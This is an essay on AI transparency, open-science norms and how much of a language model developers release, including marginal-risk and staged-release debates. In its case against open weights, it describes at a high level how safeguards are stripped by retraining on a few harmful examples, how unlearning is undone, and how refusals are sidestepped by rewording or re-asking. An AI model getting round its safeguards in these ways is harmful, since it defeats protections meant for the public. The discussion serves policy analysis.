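# Transparency of AI reasoning and open science norms for AI systems

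## What transparency and open science mean for an AI system

An AI system is transparent when people outside the organisation that built it can find out what it consists of, how it reaches its outputs and why it treated a particular person as it did. Open science is a set of norms under which researchers share their data, methods and results so that others can use them, repeat the work and find mistakes. Transparency matters to open science because scientists now study AI systems and also use them as instruments, and a result is hard for other researchers to check if it depends on a system they cannot examine.

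### How a language model is made and used

Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A developer collects a very large body of web pages, books and computer code, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start, the weights are random and so is the output. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its error on that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p nears 0. The training program calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, adjusts it slightly, and repeats the process on more text,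 often for trillions of tokens. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

A network at this stage can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on sample answers, people's ratings of answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. This is called post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert assessment, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from it. A developer that described only its original text collection would omit much of what shaped the model.

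The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The network takes the user's text, usually preceded by instructions from the company that runs the service, and returns probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, generally with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same question can therefore get different answers.

Many recent models write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the text serves as scratch paper. A model multiplying 17 by 24 can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then add the two results. The chain of thought is unusually readable evidence for an outsider, but it has limits. The company may show it as the model wrote it, show a summary by another model, or hide it. The text also does not record the computation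 inside the network that produces each token, so an answer can depend on something the chain of thought never mentions. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects what actually produced the answer, and researchers have to measure it because they cannot determine it by reading the text alone.

What outsiders can do with a model depends first on what its developer releases. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code, intermediate checkpoints and documentation. Many releases fall between these categories, and several schemes now grade them. Ntleki (2026), in *Generative AI and Open Science*, a talk at an Oxford forum on open scholarship, divides openness into six parts and pairs them by use.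 With the weights and the code that runs them, a researcher can operate the model. To study how training shaped the model, a researcher needs the training data and training code. Documentation determines whether a researcher knows what the developer tested, and the terms of access determine whether independent testing is allowed, since some contracts prohibit it entirely.

### The system, its reasoning and its decisions

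Transparency about a model's components, about how it reaches an output and about the grounds for a decision about a person are different things. *Transparency for what and whom* (van Zeeland, 2026) describes a Dutch visa case that illustrates the difference. A Moroccan woman applied to visit her husband in the Netherlands, and the authorities refused, citing deficiencies in her application. She replied that there were none, and the dispute went to court. The Dutch government's public register of algorithms showed that the visa procedure used one called Information Supported Decision-Making. The refusal had not mentioned it, and the state's defence gave the court no information about it. The judge held that the state had given insufficient reasons for the refusal. Anyone could look up that the system was in use, but the applicant still could not tell what part it had played in her case.

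Now suppose, to vary the facts, that the visa office used a language model.

- It installs a fully open model, keeps no chain of thought and sends a bare refusal. Researchers can take the system apart, but neither the reasoning nor the decision is visible to anyone.
- It rents a closed model that shows the official a raw chain of thought, which the official files away before sending the same bare refusal. The working is on record (for what it is worth), while the office has no idea what data went into the model and the applicant has learned nothing.
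- It uses a closed model with hidden reasoning, and the letter tells her that proof of her husband's income was missing, that this alone led to the refusal, and what to send. She has an explanation of the decision and nothing else.

The letter in the last variant is probably the most useful to the applicant, but she has no way to verify that the missing document really was the reason. An auditor or a court would need access to the system or its records to do that. Van Zeeland advises asking what any demand for transparency is for and whom it is for, since people who handle data must be able to say how they use it, oversight bodies must be able to understand how decisions are made, and everybody needs an understandable explanation of the risks.

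### The norms of open science

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Merton (1942) set out the standard account of what scientists owe each other. It consists of four norms, which he inferred from how scientists behave and what makes them indignant. Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed beforehand, whoever makes it. "Communism", which Merton put in quotation marks, means that findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only recognition. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Disinterestedness describes an institution that polices scientists rather than requiring them to have pure motives. Fellow experts can test their results, which makes cheating risky.

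The fourth norm, organised scepticism, matters most for AI. Merton describes it as suspending judgement while examining beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, and calls it a mandate of both the method and the institution of science. It is organised because science subjects everyone's claims to scrutiny through referees, rival laboratories and published data, rather than relying on individuals who happen to be doubtful. It depends on the sharing norm, because sceptics without access to the evidence can do little except disbelieve.

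Later critics proposed counternorms, arguing that Merton had described an ideal more than a practice. Even as an ideal, his norms give little detail about what a researcher should share, and more recent documents supply some of that detail. *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) asks that research data be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In practice that means a permanent identifier and a searchable description, a known way to access the data, formats and vocabularies that other people's software can handle, and enough information about origin and licence for a stranger to use the data properly. The principles cover algorithms and workflows as well as data.

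FAIR data need not be public. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of highly sensitive personal data, where a rich public description and clear rules for requesting access meet much of the FAIR principles even if the data stay private. An AI developer that cannot publish its training text could still describe it publicly and set clear rules for requesting access. Declining to describe the text at all is much harder to reconcile with FAIR.

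In November 2021, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on Open Science, the first international standard-setting instrument on the subject (UNESCO, 2021). According to UNESCO, 193 countries support it. The Recommendation asks states to make scientific knowledge, which it says includes publications, data, software, source code and hardware, available, accessible and reusable for everyone. It adds that when code is part of a research process, reuse and replication generally also require open data and a specification of the computing environment. By that standard, releasing only an AI model's weights is not enough for others to reuse or replicate the work.

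The Recommendation calls for access to be "as open as possible" but allows proportionate and justified restrictions on grounds that include national security, privacy and intellectual property. UNESCO adds that holders of restricted data or code may still share it with specific users under defined criteria, and that the case for a restriction may change over time. It also wants the principles to guide privately funded research. A company that withholds its training data can therefore cite an exception, but under the same text it would have to argue that withholding *all* of it is proportionate.

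Much of this sharing is meant to let people repeat each other's work. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different and sometimes contradictory ways, and proposed definitions for all disciplines to use. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each collect their own data.

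Suppose an experiment tests whether a language model scores job applications lower when the applicant's name is female. To reproduce it, a second team runs the original applications through the same model with the same code and settings, and compares the numbers. To replicate it, the team writes new applications and checks whether the gap appears again. A successful reproduction shows that the reported procedure produces the reported figures, but not that the procedure was sound, since a faulty script will give the same wrong number twice. Replication is a better test of the claim, but its success is harder to judge. In many cases the National Academies expect a reproduction to match almost bit for bit, whereas replication is often a matter of degree, and a failure to replicate may mean error, fraud or a real source of variation that nobody had noticed.

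### What openness is for

Openness is valuable as a means, not in itself. The computational biologist Casey Greene, interviewed in Koch and Greene (2026), *How to do science that matters*, sees it as a means to rigour and complains of an approach that is "open first, science second". Greene's reasons for openness are practical. As a new postdoctoral researcher, Greene kept redoing work because software that someone had already written existed only on that person's computer. Greene's laboratory now requires its code to be public by the time a paper appears, but it puts data from human subjects under controlled access where the data's status calls for it, on the view that lost privacy cannot be regained. Carly Strasser (2026), in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, agrees with Greene after a long career in the open science movement, and admits to having been "a bit fanatical" about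 it in the past.

The view that openness is a means to rigour seems right. It implies that we can judge each item a developer releases or withholds by what checking it would make possible, so a large release that permits no useful check deserves little credit. One weakness of this view is that a company can claim to secure rigour privately, by other means. Ntleki answers that whoever wants to keep something closed should bear the burden of proof, and should have to meet it again as circumstances change.

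People also want openness for reasons other than rigour. Strasser likes open-weight models partly because a scientist can run one on a local machine without sending any data to an AI company. That is a good reason to want the weights, but it concerns control over one's own work and would hold even if nobody knew how the model had been trained. In her 2026 talk *AI and Open Science*, the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli counts six competing meanings of open science. It can refer to digital tools and online access, forms of ownership and exchange, a value that defines research, working practices such as reproducibility, the conditions a claim must meet to count as scientific, or a political hope for science across borders.

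People who argue about whether a model is "open" are often using different items from that list. A developer that posts weights under a permissive licence has done well on ownership and online access but may have done almost nothing for critical scrutiny. Leonelli scathingly rejects the idea that "slapping stuff on internet" amounts to transparency, and prefers to see openness as a relationship between people who can work out together what the data mean. Sometimes that means less immediate access. For example, a laboratory might publish a description of its data and require anyone who wants the data to get in touch. Leonelli accepts that this is hard to reconcile with UNESCO's "for everyone", but argues that access will always favour some users and that the criteria for choosing them should be public.

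### Why the norms fit AI badly

The AI system being studied is often a commercial product. Merton described the general problem in 1942, when he wrote that the scientific norm of sharing was incompatible with treating technology as private property. He quoted an American court on an inventor's rights over his invention: "He may withhold the knowledge of it from the public." Since 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and cited the risk of misuse, developers have been able to give safety, as well as property, as a reason for withholding their work.

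Commercial control also affects researchers who only want to use AI, not study it. Ntleki points out that a provider can update a model without announcing it, so the scientist ends up using a different model under the same name. The provider also holds the records. During the 2026 dispute over AI-generated mathematics, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster wondered whether his sessions with an OpenAI tool had contributed to the company's solution of a major problem. Citing press reports, Strasser writes that OpenAI first said it could not rule out that data derived from his use had helped improve its models, and later said that such an influence was impossible in his case.

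Full publication would deal with much of that, but the network's computation would still be obscure. When a chemist publishes a method, a competent reader can usually see what each step is for. A language model's published method explains how training produced the weights, but nobody chose their individual values or knows in advance what any one of them does. As Ntleki puts it, weights "encode, but do not explain, behaviour". Anyone with the files and the hardware can inspect every operation, but a model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token it writes.

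A visa scorecard might give an applicant two points for a job and three for a return ticket, and refuse everyone below five. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, so publishing it is enough to explain its decisions. Publishing a large neural network only gives researchers material from which they might work out an explanation.

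## Deciding how much of a model to release

A developer must decide which parts of a trained model to release, and to whom. The table lists the main options, from least to most open.

| Choice | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Read whatever the developer writes about the model | Everything |
| Use through a service | Send in text and study what comes back, within the terms of use | The power to monitor, filter, change or withdraw the model |
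| Structured access | If chosen, run agreed tests (sometimes with safeguards off) or examine weights and records under supervision | The choice of who sees what, and for how long |
| Open weights | Run the model privately, retrain it, study its internal computation, keep one version indefinitely | The training data and code, but no control over use |
| Full release | All of that, and also trace behaviour back to the training data or repeat the training with changes | Very little |

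This ladder is imperfect, since an auditor with structured access may see training records that people who download the weights never will. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models, developed the framework together.

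### The case for open models

The argument from scrutiny is that outsiders should get the model and the material behind it because developers have an interest in describing their models favourably, outsiders find faults that insiders miss, and some faults are visible only to someone who can examine more than the model's outputs. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), published by Ai2, the nonprofit institute behind the fully open Olmo models, supports this with cases. Arb Research and several universities studied Olmo 3's checkpoints alongside its training text and found that a model can seem to improve because its training data contains reworded test questions. Another group used Olmo models to check whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on.

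Ai2 has an obvious stake here, but the cases are good. They are cases of *full* release, though, and the weights alone would not have been enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. So the argument best supports a kind of release that few developers make. With only the weights, researchers can still study the network's internals, and safety testers can attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. A closed developer can reply that structured access would allow all of this. That is true, but the developer would then choose who examines its model.

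The argument from reproducibility is that researchers should use models that nobody can take away, because other people have to be able to repeat their work and a company can change or retire its model at any time. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a company's safety filters can prevent some studies, such as simulations of online behavior that include toxic remarks. A company could address part of this problem by promising to keep old versions available, but the research would then depend on the company keeping that promise.

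Advocates also argue that openness advances science by letting people build on each other's work. Most universities cannot afford to train a capable model from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices (3.3 million chip-hours at $1.80 each). If developers publish their models, poorer groups can start from those. This argument assumes that faster progress is good, whoever makes it. Nick Bostrom questioned that assumption in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that openness could intensify a race between developers, because a developer can slow down for safety only if it has a comfortable lead. He still favoured openness about safety methods and a project's goals.

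The fourth argument, which Bostrom also granted, is that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. A closed developer decides alone what its model will refuse to do, what it costs and who may use it. Anyone with the weights can make those decisions differently, so publication spreads control. The argument seems right about how models are used but much weaker about who produces them. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will loosen the concentrated markets for chips and computing, and people who download a model still depend on its maker to publish the next one. A model's size also limits who can run it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and few university departments own the machines to run it.

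### The case against

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues gave the case against its standard form in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted most of the benefits above, but argued that for some highly capable models the risks of publishing the weights might soon outweigh them, and that developers should look for other ways to get the same benefits. Put as premises, their worry runs roughly as follows:

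1. A sufficiently capable model can help people do serious harm.
2. Safeguards are the main thing that stops it from helping them.
3. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.
4. The developer cannot recall the weights.

It follows that publishing such a model permanently gives everyone an unguarded version of it.

The third premise has the most evidence behind it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo that. Tse and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples was enough, and note that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Developers have also tried "unlearning", or training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers broke leading methods by retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. One competent team can strip a model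 of its safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Often this isn't necessary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, met few refusals when it tried recent open models on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the testers asked again.

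Defenders of open release reply that the safeguards on closed models fail too. People get around them with cleverly worded requests, and some companies sell retraining services that can weaken them. The defenders are right that a closed model isn't necessarily safe, but it still differs from an open one because the company can patch a weakness it finds and ban the customer who exploited it.

Scientists and security officials agree on the fourth premise, that nobody can withdraw open weights after release, but scientists consider this an advantage and security officials consider it a danger. The officials worry mostly about harmful uses that nobody foresaw. If someone discovers one a year after release, the developer of an open model can only warn people.

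The size of the largest models gives the public only limited protection, because attackers can rent the expensive machines needed to run them. Tse and colleagues think size helps in part, and expect misuse of frontier open models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But AISI put the price of a long simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, at $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5. At $1.19, cost will not stop many people, although a hosting company might notice what they are doing.

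The commercial objection to releasing weights is that it leaves companies less money to train the next model. Companies recover the high cost of training by charging for use, but once the weights are public, any hosting firm can sell the same model without having to recover that cost. Rivals may also learn from the model, a fear that applies to published reasoning as well. Against this, Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, had open weights in August 2026, and Moonshot sells access to its own open models, though heavy use doesn't establish that a model is profitable. Lost revenue is a company's reason for keeping a model closed. It becomes a reason for the public only if nobody would otherwise pay for the training, and Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights,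 data and code.

That leaves the first two premises, and how much harm a published model really adds.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging an open model by its *marginal* risk, which is the harm people would do with it beyond the harm they would do anyway with existing tools and closed models. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen adds little risk if the same explanation is in an encyclopaedia. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps for assessing marginal risk and found six of the studies incomplete, including the analysis of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

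They then assessed the automated discovery of software flaws and judged the marginal risk low. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images of real people, because open image models had made these easy for non-experts to create and the software could run on a phone. The evidence on hacking has changed a great deal since 2024, so applying the same six steps now leads to a different answer, for example when a small criminal group wants to break into a modest company's network.

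1. *Name the threat.* The group has some technical skill and little money. It downloads a model and directs it to find a way in and move from machine to machine.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers already have free tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it crashes, and Metasploit, a kit for testing break-ins. They also have a natural advantage, since they need one usable flaw and the defender has to close them all.
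3. *Describe the existing defences.* Companies layer their protections so that one failure is not fatal, install updates, and sometimes pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way. In July 2026 AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full break-in takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying.
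5. *Ask how easily defenders can adapt.* They can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and they can use stronger closed models some months earlier. A small company with no security staff may do neither.
6. *State the assumptions.* The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The 2024 analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

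The result depends heavily on the baseline in step 4. Compared with a fuzzer, K3 adds a lot. The leading closed models are more capable than K3, averaging 28.5 of the 32 steps. K3 may still add something compared with them, because the testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, while a criminal who rents one has to deal with those safeguards and with a company that may be watching. How much K3 adds in that case depends on how often the safeguards work, which a comparison of raw ability does not measure. On balance, "low" no longer looks like a safe answer for this threat, and the old analysis is most outdated at the sixth step.

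Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the test to settle whether to publish a model. It does not weigh benefits against harms, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. If each developer compares its model with the open models already available, every release can look harmless while the total risk climbs, so Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

Their own framework uses the estimate to decide how much of a model to release. They want developers to judge a model by what a skilled attacker could make it do after retraining, so an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. If the risk is acceptable even with the model's safeguards removed, the developer publishes the weights. If the risk is tolerable only with controls, the developer uses staged or structured access. If the model crosses a red line, the developer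 suspends the release.

### Staged release, from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

Staged release began with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, tiny by today's standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In February 2019, the company published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May, it published a medium-sized version and gave the larger ones to selected partners.

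OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, by which time it had some evidence about the risks. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

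The record does not establish much about whether the caution over GPT-2 was warranted, though people sometimes cite it as a false alarm. The feared harm did not appear, but nobody knows what an immediate release would have done, and other groups had published larger models before November anyway. The nine-month delay gave outsiders time to run tests. Norms also spread a little. OpenAI lists the makers of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, among those who held back their largest versions. OpenAI sold its next model, GPT-3, as a service and did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025. Before releasing that model, its researchers retrained it for biological and cyber misuse to see the worst that an attacker might get from it.

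Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows how staged release has changed. OpenAI had released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, whereas Z.AI released a single model to progressively wider audiences. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then a wider group of users got access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This design is better because the partners test the same model that everyone will later have. But it works as a check only if the company is willing to halt the release. If the last stage is certain to happen, the earlier ones only give defenders more time.

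### How far open models trail closed ones

How much time they need, and have, depends on the lag between closed models and open ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations.

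Estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated it at four to eight months in December 2025. In September 2026, Mozilla cited an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI and calculated 4.4 months from METR's data. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need.

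Open models can trail closed ones by only a few months and still be much less capable. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every *d* months and open models are *L* months behind, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. Mozilla's figures of 4.4 months for the lag and 5.5 months for the doubling time give a ratio of 1.74. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 2.8. Something like this may have happened in hacking. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps it had seen, from two closed models, and warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match them. In July, CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a test of writing working attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine. Leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder.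 They gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, compared with none for K3.

### Removing dangerous material before release

If outsiders can remove any safeguard added at the end of training, developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous skill for a user to restore. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered text resisted harmful retraining far better than models given safeguards afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a document, and researchers do not yet know which training text produces which ability.

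Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in the later trial-and-error stage. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

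Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. By Moonshot's own count, the earlier K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

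The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 points out of 57.2) and left a model that succeeds about four times out of five, which matters more to anyone defending a computer network. Timing may partly explain the small effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, so the company was filtering additions to a model that had already learned a good deal. Hacking is probably hard to filter in any case, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as repairing one.

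The 81% score does not measure what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it on the missing material, which is what matters for an open release. Still, Maier is right that a with-and-without comparison is rare and that other developers could publish one too. Moonshot also stated a rule that it does not want open weights to push hacking capabilities beyond those of models already available. It says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a marginal-risk argument with closed models as the baseline, and it has the weakness described above, since those models come with safeguards and K3.1 Pro's users can remove theirs. At the launch, Moonshot promised to publish the full weights by 4 November.

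### The American debate over restrictions

Several of the most capable open models are Chinese, so the debate in Washington over open weights came to be about China. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of Axios reporting, officials in July 2026 were looking for ways short of a ban, such as procurement rules and security warnings, to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered the harsher measure of adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their technology without a government licence.

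In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House's planned voluntary review of advanced models before release would exclude cheaper open ones. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that no Entity List action had followed and that the government was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans.

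These measures mostly address dependence on a foreign supplier, not misuse. A procurement ban can keep a Chinese model out of a government office, but it does not stop a criminal who already has a copy. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, since a model of K3's size is useless without a great deal of it. A general ban on using Chinese weights would mainly restrict people who obey the law, including American researchers who download these models to look for flaws.

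## Publishing a model and its training data

A developer that publishes a model must choose what to include in the release. The weights are the product of months of work, and outsiders have many questions about that work. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) call the whole process the "model flow" and argue that a release should include all of it, down to each checkpoint and the data behind it, though most releases include far less.

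### What each component allows

Nobody can run, retrain or study a model's weights without the architecture, the code that specifies how the weights fit together. Researchers who compare models also need to know how their architectures differ. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) covers Olmo 3 alongside GPT-2 and Pythia, an older family of research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI. These models apply normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network from growing too large, at different points. Anyone who finds a difference between two of the models should rule out normalisation as the cause before attributing the difference to the training data.

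In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Haddad and colleagues (2024) also ask for the final optimiser state, the running figures the training program uses to calculate how far to move each weight. Without it, a researcher can train the model further but cannot resume exactly where the developer stopped.

Training code records the settings of the run, such as the learning rate and the order of the training text. A team that has the code can change one setting, train a small model both ways and measure the effect, without having to guess at settings the paper left out.

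The training data shows what the model could have learned from, and the filtering code shows how the developer selected that data. Ai2 published both the 6 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main training mix and the pool of 9 trillion it drew them from, so another team can make a different selection and see what changes. The pool is still limited because Ai2 had already cleaned the text in it.

Checkpoints let researchers find out when a model acquired a behaviour, which they can't learn from the finished model alone. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses several Olmo models at each stage of post-training, from the base model, through versions trained on sample answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, to the finished assistant. If a habit appears between two of these versions, the training between them is the likely cause. The study also lists a snapshot hash for each model,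 which identifies the exact files.

A benchmark score depends on the evaluation code as well as the model. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, note that a score can change with the exact wording of the prompt or the point at which the software cuts off a long input, or because a script misreads a correct answer. An outsider who gets a lower score than the developer did needs the code to find out why.

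The documentation usually includes a model card, which covers intended uses, test results and known risks, and a data card, which covers similar information about a dataset. Code can show that a developer removed a certain kind of web page, but only a written account can explain why or mention other filters that the developer tried and dropped.

The licence determines what people may do with the released material. White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence, so a careful user has no clear permission to do anything with them. They also think developers often choose the wrong kind of licence. Apache 2.0 and MIT are software licences, but model weights are data, and nobody has tested in court how a software licence applies to them.

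A complaint about Kimi K3 shows how the components work together. In Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, a professor of data analytics describes asking Kimi's app to build a teaching tool about major protests in history. The tool covered England's Peasants' Revolt, Gandhi's Salt March, the Arab Spring and Black Lives Matter, but nothing from China. It was a single test, and Jasser admits that the app may filter what the model produces. There are at least four possible explanations, and each needs different evidence:

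- The app removed the Chinese protests. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the app and check.
- Post-training taught the model to avoid them. A researcher would compare the base model with the later versions.
- The developer filtered them out of the training text. The filtering code and the unfiltered pool would show this.
- The text never contained much about them. Only the data can settle that.

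Moonshot published the weights, so outsiders can test the first explanation directly. They mostly have to judge the other three from the model's behaviour.

A full release also lets others repeat the entire training run, but hardly anyone will. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $2.75 million, excluding the research that led to the recipe. Most outsiders work on a smaller scale, and for them Ai2 published sample mixes of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens. On 30 November 2026 it also released Olmicro, five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) explains that a family of models trained on one recipe at several sizes gives researchers a controlled way to study learning, as Pythia has since 2023.

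### Two yardsticks for openness

The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues developed with the Linux Foundation, sorts releases into three classes. Each class includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and supporting software |
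| I, Open Science | Also the training datasets, the code that processed them, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper |

The framework separates completeness, meaning how many components a developer publishes, from openness, meaning whether their licences let people use them freely. A component under a restrictive licence does not count. BLOOM, a large model from the BigScience research collaboration, came with a licence that forbids certain uses, so White and colleagues call it "source-available" rather than open. They make a large exception for training datasets, which count under any licence or none, presumably because hardly any developer could meet a stricter rule.

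The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. A system either meets this definition or does not. To meet it, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and for processing the data, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2024).

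The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* sets different requirements for four kinds of training data. Developers must share data that they are legally free to pass on. For publicly viewable data and data for sale, they must say exactly where to get it. They must describe data they can't share, such as medical records, in enough detail that, for example, a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

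OSI's definition and the framework differ most on models released without their training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and publishes everything except the records, which it describes thoroughly. The model qualifies as open source under OSI's definition, but it can reach at most Class II under the framework. Now suppose a company trains a model on text it could freely share, but publishes only its code and a short data card. That model can also reach Class II, but it fails OSI's definition because the company withheld data it was free to publish.

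OSI bases its position on what people need to modify a system. Its software definition requires source code because programmers change software by editing that code, and OSI argues that training data plays a different role. Developers usually change a model by training it further, and the volunteers who helped write the AI definition judged the training and processing code more important for this than the data. OSI adds that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

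This is a good argument about modification, but it does little to help someone check a developer's claims. A researcher who wants to know whether the training data included the test questions needs the text itself, because a description is rarely enough. OSI concedes that its definition enables full reproducibility and transparency without requiring them. Class I is the better standard for scientific scrutiny, even though it excludes some useful models for reasons outside their makers' control.

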